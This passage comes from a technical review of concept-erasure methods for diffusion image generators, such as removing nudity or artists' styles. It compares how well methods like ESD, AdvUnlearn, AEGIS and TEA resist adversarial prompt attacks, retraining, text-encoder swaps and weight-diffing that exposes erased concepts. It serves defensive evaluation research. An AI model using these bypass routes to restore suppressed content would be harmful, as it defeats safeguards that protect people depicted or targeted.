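| Van Gogh, first choice | 2% | 32% | 10% | 56% |
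| Van Gogh, first three | 16% | 76% | 32% | 90% |
| Church | 14% | 60% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% | 40% | 98% |

ESD was the most resistant of the methods tested on most tasks, but the attack still multiplied its failures on every concept in the table. With 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. As with classifiers, the rates are minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

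### Removed or only disconnected

Adding a few words to a prompt does not change a model's weights. If those words make the model draw churches again after the concept was erased, the weights must still hold enough information to draw something that a classifier recognises as a church. It is harder to tell how much of the concept remains.

Erasure may have mainly changed how the model responds to the concept's name, so that other inputs can still produce the same pictures. Or the model may have lost much of the concept, and the search may have assembled a likeness from parts that remain, such as a steeple and arched windows. An automatic judge would count both as successes. Running the same search on a generator that had never seen the concept would help distinguish the two explanations.

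Li and colleagues found some evidence for disconnection. They compared the model's noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. ESD apparently altered the model's response to one word and its closest synonym rather than to the whole group of related words.

In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that erased concepts are often "suppressed, not removed". Some return after harmless further training or when the user changes the sampling procedure.

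Complete removal may be difficult because concepts share weights. Mansi and colleagues switched off the few weights that seemed most important for Van Gogh's style, which removed the style but also made unrelated pictures worse. When they did the same for "dog", the model still drew dogs. They infer that knowledge of a concrete object is spread across the network.

Retraining is another way to test erasure, because a model that has lost only the link between a concept and its name should relearn the concept quickly. Mansi and colleagues briefly trained their own erased model on several hundred nude photographs, and the share of test pictures flagged as unsafe rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. This suggests that the erasure removed more than the link to the name, but an attacker could train for much longer.

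The distinction matters most when a developer publishes the weights. Someone who has them can retrain the model to restore the connection, while on a hosted service it may be enough that no prompt leads to the concept.

### AdvUnlearn's two-level objective

AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method, applies adversarial training to prompts. Ordinary erasure trains the model on the concept's name. AdvUnlearn first searches for a prompt that still makes the model produce the concept, then trains on that prompt instead.

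As before, e(z, c) is the noise that the model in training predicts for latent z with prompt c, and e* is the prediction of the frozen original. Let c be the concept's name, a the adversarial prompt and r an unrelated prompt. In the formulation that Li and colleagues give, the outer problem is

minimise over the weights: |e(z, a) − target|² + λ · |e(z, r) − e*(z, r)|²

and the inner problem chooses a as the prompt near c that minimises

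|e(z, a) − e*(z, c)|²

All three terms are averages over denoising stages. The target is usually a prediction steered away from the concept, as in ESD. The table compares the parts with those of Mądry's min-max objective.

| | Mądry's adversarial training | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | the pixels of a training image | the prompt that names the concept |
| Limit on the change | a budget ε in a stated norm | how much of the prompt's embedding may change |
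| Inner problem | raise the loss for the correct label | match the original model's prediction for the concept |
| Outer problem | lower that same loss | match a target without the concept |
| Ordinary inputs | no separate term | the λ term keeps predictions for unrelated prompts unchanged |

Mądry's attacker and defender share one loss, while AdvUnlearn uses different losses for its inner search and outer training. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.30 with the concept's name, and the target was 0.10. Suppose one nearby prompt now gives 0.28 and another gives 0.45. The search picks the first because 0.28 is closer to 0.30. Its outer loss is (0.28 − 0.10)² = 0.032. The second prompt has a larger outer loss of 0.123 and might show the concept more strongly, but training doesn't use it.

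If the search were perfect and the outer loss fell to zero, no nearby prompt could produce a prediction closer to the original prediction than the target is. This guarantee is weaker than Mądry's, which concerns the label itself, because a model can draw the same forbidden content with many different noise predictions. Danskin's theorem, the usual reason for holding the adversarial example fixed during a training step, also requires the same loss at both levels.

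AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder rather than the noise predictor. Yin and colleagues write that this is equally effective, takes less computation and transfers better to other models. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *TEA* that earlier research traced visual attributes to a few components of the text encoder, while the noise predictor spreads them over many layers. A developer can therefore change the encoder with less risk to unrelated content.

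If erasure changes only the text encoder, the noise predictor retains everything it learned about the concept. The method disconnects the concept from prompts, so replacing the altered encoder with the original removes the protection.

### What AdvUnlearn gained

Later papers have re-tested AdvUnlearn and found very different results. The table gives attack success rates for nudity. The last row is an average over three fixed sets of adversarial prompts.

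| Test | Original model | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues | 100% | 73.24% | 64.79% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Mansi and colleagues | 79.7% | 76.1% | 21.1% |
| P4D, Li and colleagues | 100% | 87.94% | 80.14% |
| P4D, Mansi and colleagues | 98.9% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Fixed prompts, Farashah and colleagues | 92.58% | 32.62% | 1.38% |

Li and colleagues trained the noise predictor in every method they compared, including AdvUnlearn, which was not designed to be used that way. This choice probably explains much of the disagreement. In their setting, searching for adversarial prompts lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success by only about 8 points compared with ESD. A large part of AdvUnlearn's advantage elsewhere may therefore come from training the text encoder rather than the search.

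Image quality also fell. Li and colleagues report a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 16.7 for the original model, 18.18 for ESD and 19.34 for AdvUnlearn. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.311 to 0.302 for ESD and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn. In Farashah's test, which gives the CLIP score multiplied by 100, it fell from 31.45 to 29.17 for AdvUnlearn.

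STEREO and RACE also combine a search for adversarial inputs with erasure, but they train the noise predictor. In Li's comparison, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO 14.08% of the time, far less often than against AdvUnlearn. P4D succeeded against STEREO 45.77% of the time. STEREO's FID of 18.27 was close to ESD's, but its CLIP score of 0.286 was the lowest in the comparison.

RACE reduces the computation needed for the search. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found that RACE suppressed nudity for 84.5% of ordinary nudity prompts, compared with 93% for ESD. They used no optimised prompts, so this comparison does not measure the robustness RACE was built to provide.

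### How well the inner search works

Yin and colleagues' criticism of searches that use few samples also applies to adversarial erasure. AdvUnlearn estimates its inner loss from one new sample at each search step, and RACE reuses a single sample throughout the search.

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues partly erased three concepts with ESD and searched for adversarial embeddings in four ways. They scored each resulting picture by its CLIP similarity to the erased concept.

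| Search | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples at each step | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 | 26.22 |
| One new sample at each step (AdvUnlearn) | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 | 24.97 |
| One sample throughout (RACE) | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 | 23.79 |
| One sample, with a semantic term | 26.69 | 23.42 | 24.08 | 24.73 |

The result supports the criticism for nudity, but for Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn's search nearly matches the full one while using less compute. The last row shows the search from Yin's own method, S-GRACE, which adds a term to keep the embedding's meaning close to the concept as the original text encoder represents it. On average, this search does slightly worse than AdvUnlearn's, though it needs fewer samples.

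S-GRACE then trains the text encoder to move the adversarial embeddings away from the concept and towards something similar but harmless, while keeping the embeddings of a set of related prompts unchanged. The process takes four minutes. The comparison may favour S-GRACE, because CLIP both guides the search and scores the results here.

### AEGIS and the choice of target

AEGIS deals with a different weakness. ESD steers the model away from a single word, which Li and colleagues suspect lies too far from the centre of the group of related words. They replace the word with an embedding, optimised so that the original model's prediction for it resembles both the original model's and the current model's predictions for the concept's name. Training then steers the model away from this embedding.

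Adding the new target to existing erasure methods also made them much harder to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 76.05% to 26.06% when Li and colleagues added the target to ESD, and from 64.79% to 5.63% when they added it to AdvUnlearn.

To protect other concepts, AEGIS penalises changes to the original weights, so it needs no extra pictures or prompts. This penalty can conflict with erasure. Let g be the gradient of the erasure loss and h the gradient of the penalty. If they point in partly opposite directions, AEGIS uses

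g − ω · (g·h / |h|²) · h

where ω lies between 0 and 1. Take g = (3, −1) and h = (0, 1). With ω = 1 the result is (3, 0), which removes the part of the erasure step that conflicts with the penalty. With ω = 0.5 it is (3, −0.5). If the gradients do not conflict, AEGIS uses g unchanged.

Against the complete method, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time and P4D 12.06%. The method's FID was 17.43, better than that of ESD or AdvUnlearn. SalUn came closest in robustness, with UnlearnDiffAtk succeeding 11.27% of the time, but its FID of 33.62 indicates badly damaged pictures.

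### TRuST and HOSE

TRuST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, changes only the cross-attention weights that matter most for the concept being erased. It finds them by measuring how strongly each weight affects the CLIP similarity between the concept's name and the image the model generates. Which weights matter most changes during training, so TRuST identifies them again after every step, whereas older methods such as SalUn choose them once.

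One version of TRuST (CSR) makes the noise prediction less sensitive to these weights, and the other (CIP) penalises the number of such weights. The published CIP formula counts the weights above a threshold. A count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so it is unclear how the penalty guides training. Both versions add a term that preserves the model's predictions for ordinary photographs.

CIP gave the lowest attack success rates, 1.18% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 0.27% for P4D, and raised the FID by only 0.016. However, in a later test in the same paper, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against CIP 3.9% to 4.9% of the time, depending on the numerical precision. The highest precision gave the highest rate, about four times the first figure. Either result would be a large improvement on ESD, but the 1.18% figure needs independent confirmation.

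*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them. It finds the directions along which the embeddings of ordinary captions vary, then allows edits only along the remaining directions. If ordinary captions vary only in the first of two coordinates and the concept's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), an edit that acts only on the second coordinate leaves the captions' outputs unchanged but can still alter the concept's output. Real captions and concepts overlap more, so HOSE allows larger edits in deep layers, which carry more of the meaning, than in shallow ones, which carry texture and edges.

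On ordinary prompts, HOSE reduced the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 560 to 116. Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, it reduced these detections by 92%, from 231 to 19, but reduced the share of pictures flagged as harmful by only 55%, from 44.4% to 20.0%. Wei and colleagues say the protection against violence is weaker because violence is abstract and has no fixed appearance.

Wei and colleagues consider nudity the weaker point under P4D, because their cautious edits to shallow layers leave textures that the attack can exploit. Yet nudity detections fell by 73% and the share of harmful pictures by 62%, so violence remained proportionally harder to suppress under both attacks. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on body parts and the second on pictures. RECE, an older method, left fewer harmful pictures than HOSE in both tests. Wei and colleagues did not compare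 HOSE with AdvUnlearn.

### TEA and the text encoder

TEA, like AdvUnlearn, trains only the text encoder, but it does not search for attack prompts. Farashah and colleagues pair each prompt that contains the concept with similar prompts that omit it. A discriminator network learns to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. An additional loss term keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

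They also prove that the average rate at which concept prompts produce the concept is at most the rate for harmless prompts plus a term that measures how well the best classifier can separate the two sets of embeddings. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and the second term is 4%, concept prompts do so at most 5% of the time. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the bound does not rule that out because it covers only the average over a chosen set of prompts.

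On three fixed sets of attack prompts, the average success rate against TEA was 1.14%, slightly below the 1.38% against AdvUnlearn. TEA's images also matched ordinary prompts better than AdvUnlearn's, with a CLIP score of 30.72. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, TEA lowered the attack success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA resists retraining.

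### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Some of these tests reuse prompts that an attacker wrote for another model, and others search for new prompts against the erased model. Mansi and colleagues call the first kind of attacker static and the second adaptive. The same attack can be used either way. Li and colleagues optimised P4D prompts against each erased model, as did Mansi and colleagues, while Farashah's main table uses a ready-made set of P4D prompts.

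| Method | Fixed prompts | Attacks using the erased model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Ring-A-Bell 3.52% | UnlearnDiffAtk 8.45%, P4D 12.06% |
| TRuST (CIP) | Ring-A-Bell 0.83%, MMA-Diffusion 6.2% | UnlearnDiffAtk 1.18%, P4D 0.27% |
| TEA | 1.14% on average over three sets | UnlearnDiffAtk 4% |
| HOSE | Ring-A-Bell, 92% fewer nudity detections | P4D, 73% fewer nudity detections |

Testing only on fixed prompts can make a weak method look strong. In Farashah's comparison, GLoCE, which adds small switchable modules to the noise predictor, had a rate of 3.10% on the three fixed prompt sets, close to TEA's 1.14%. But in a white-box test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE and 4% against TEA.

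In the TRuST results, by contrast, MMA-Diffusion succeeded more often than either white-box attack, even though Mansi and colleagues prepared its prompts without access to the erased model. Athalye and colleagues treated this pattern in classifiers as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The evidence is weaker here because the attacks start from different prompts, but it is still a good reason to test TRuST with searches that use no gradients.

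Even the adaptive tests don't meet the standard Tramèr and colleagues set for testing classifier defences. These tests apply published attacks to a new model, which accounts for the model's weights but not necessarily for how the defence works. An attack designed around TRuST's choice of weights or TEA's discriminator might succeed more often.

### What robust erasure does to ordinary pictures

FID does not measure whether each picture shows what its prompt describes. Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore tested 17 ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless prompts that require the right combination of things, such as a green banana and a brown dog. They used T2I-CompBench++, which covers colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers, among other things, and GenEval, which tests for the requested objects and their properties.

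| Method | Nudity prompts suppressed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 17.87 | 0.321 | 0.459 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.321 | 0.466 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | 0.324 | 0.440 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | 0.287 | 0.408 |
| RACE | 84.5% | 19.10 | 0.273 | not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | 0.203 | 0.412 |
| SalUn | 100% | 22.97 | 0.166 | 0.137 |

AdvUnlearn's FID rose by only 0.6, but its score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 36.6%, since pictures can look natural and still show the wrong thing. Its score for colours halved, and it often left out the first object in a prompt that named several. But on GenEval, AdvUnlearn lost about 10%, no more than ESD, so the measured damage depends heavily on the benchmark.

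AdvUnlearn also damaged content close to the erased concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed the nudity from nudity prompts, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". On these harmless prompts, the score for how well images matched the prompt fell by 64.5% for AdvUnlearn and 9.2% for ESD.

They conclude that strong erasure and sound composition conflict. ACE is an exception in their results, since it suppressed nearly all nudity without lowering either average, but the nudity prompts in this study were ordinary. UCE, which edits cross-attention weights directly, also kept its composition scores nearly intact, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 79.58% of the time in Li's tests. ACE would need a similar test before anyone could call it both robust and harmless to other content.

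AEGIS, TRuST and TEA all report good image quality, based mainly on FID and CLIP scores. Mansi and colleagues also used TIFA, which measures how faithfully an image follows its prompt, and found almost no loss. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score was also only slightly lower than the original model's (0.799 compared with 0.813), so TIFA may also miss the kind of damage that T2I-CompBench++ detects.

### Finding out what a developer erased

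An attacker normally has to know which concept to look for. A developer may keep the list of erased concepts secret, for instance when it contains the names of people who asked for protection. Deng and colleagues show that the weights can reveal it. Their method, TRACER, compares an edited model with the public original and searches a large vocabulary for the words that best explain the changes. It also estimates how many concepts the developer erased.

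TRACER works without generating pictures or knowing the erasure method. Deng and colleagues report that it runs in seconds, at least 133 times faster than the alternatives they adapted, and identifies the concepts more accurately. But it needs both sets of weights, so it threatens published models rather than hosted services.

The difference between the two sets of weights shows where the developer intervened, and it could do so even if the concept were completely gone. The finding therefore does not settle whether erasure removes concepts. Even complete removal may not be enough for privacy, because the edit can expose the people it was meant to protect.

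### How far the lessons from classifiers apply

Concept erasure also needs to be tested with strong attacks. ESD and UCE both suppressed about 93% of ordinary nudity prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against each more than 70% of the time. Testing with fixed attack prompts similarly made GLoCE look safer than it was.

Training against an attack also helps in both image classification and concept erasure, although the evidence for erasure is less clear. AdvUnlearn trains on adversarial prompts but also changes which component is modified, and Li's comparison suggests that the prompts alone contribute modestly to robustness. TEA reached similar robustness on fixed prompts without training on attack prompts. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, by contrast, all rely on adversarial training.

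The min-max formulation is mostly an analogy. Mądry's attacker must stay within the budget used in training. AdvUnlearn searches only near the concept's name during training, but a real attacker can type anything. It is therefore like a classifier trained against small changes and then attacked without any limit.

Robustness seems to reduce quality in both fields, but the causes may differ. Robust classifiers give up fragile features that help on unaltered images, and training on more data has recovered much of the lost accuracy. Erasure damages other content because concepts share weights, and these studies give no evidence that more data would repair the damage. AEGIS suggests that a better target can reduce it, at least as measured by FID.

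Erasure research also lacks a standard benchmark like RobustBench. Until it has one, reported success rates will depend on who trained the model and which part of it they changed. For example, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn is 21% in one paper and 65% in another.
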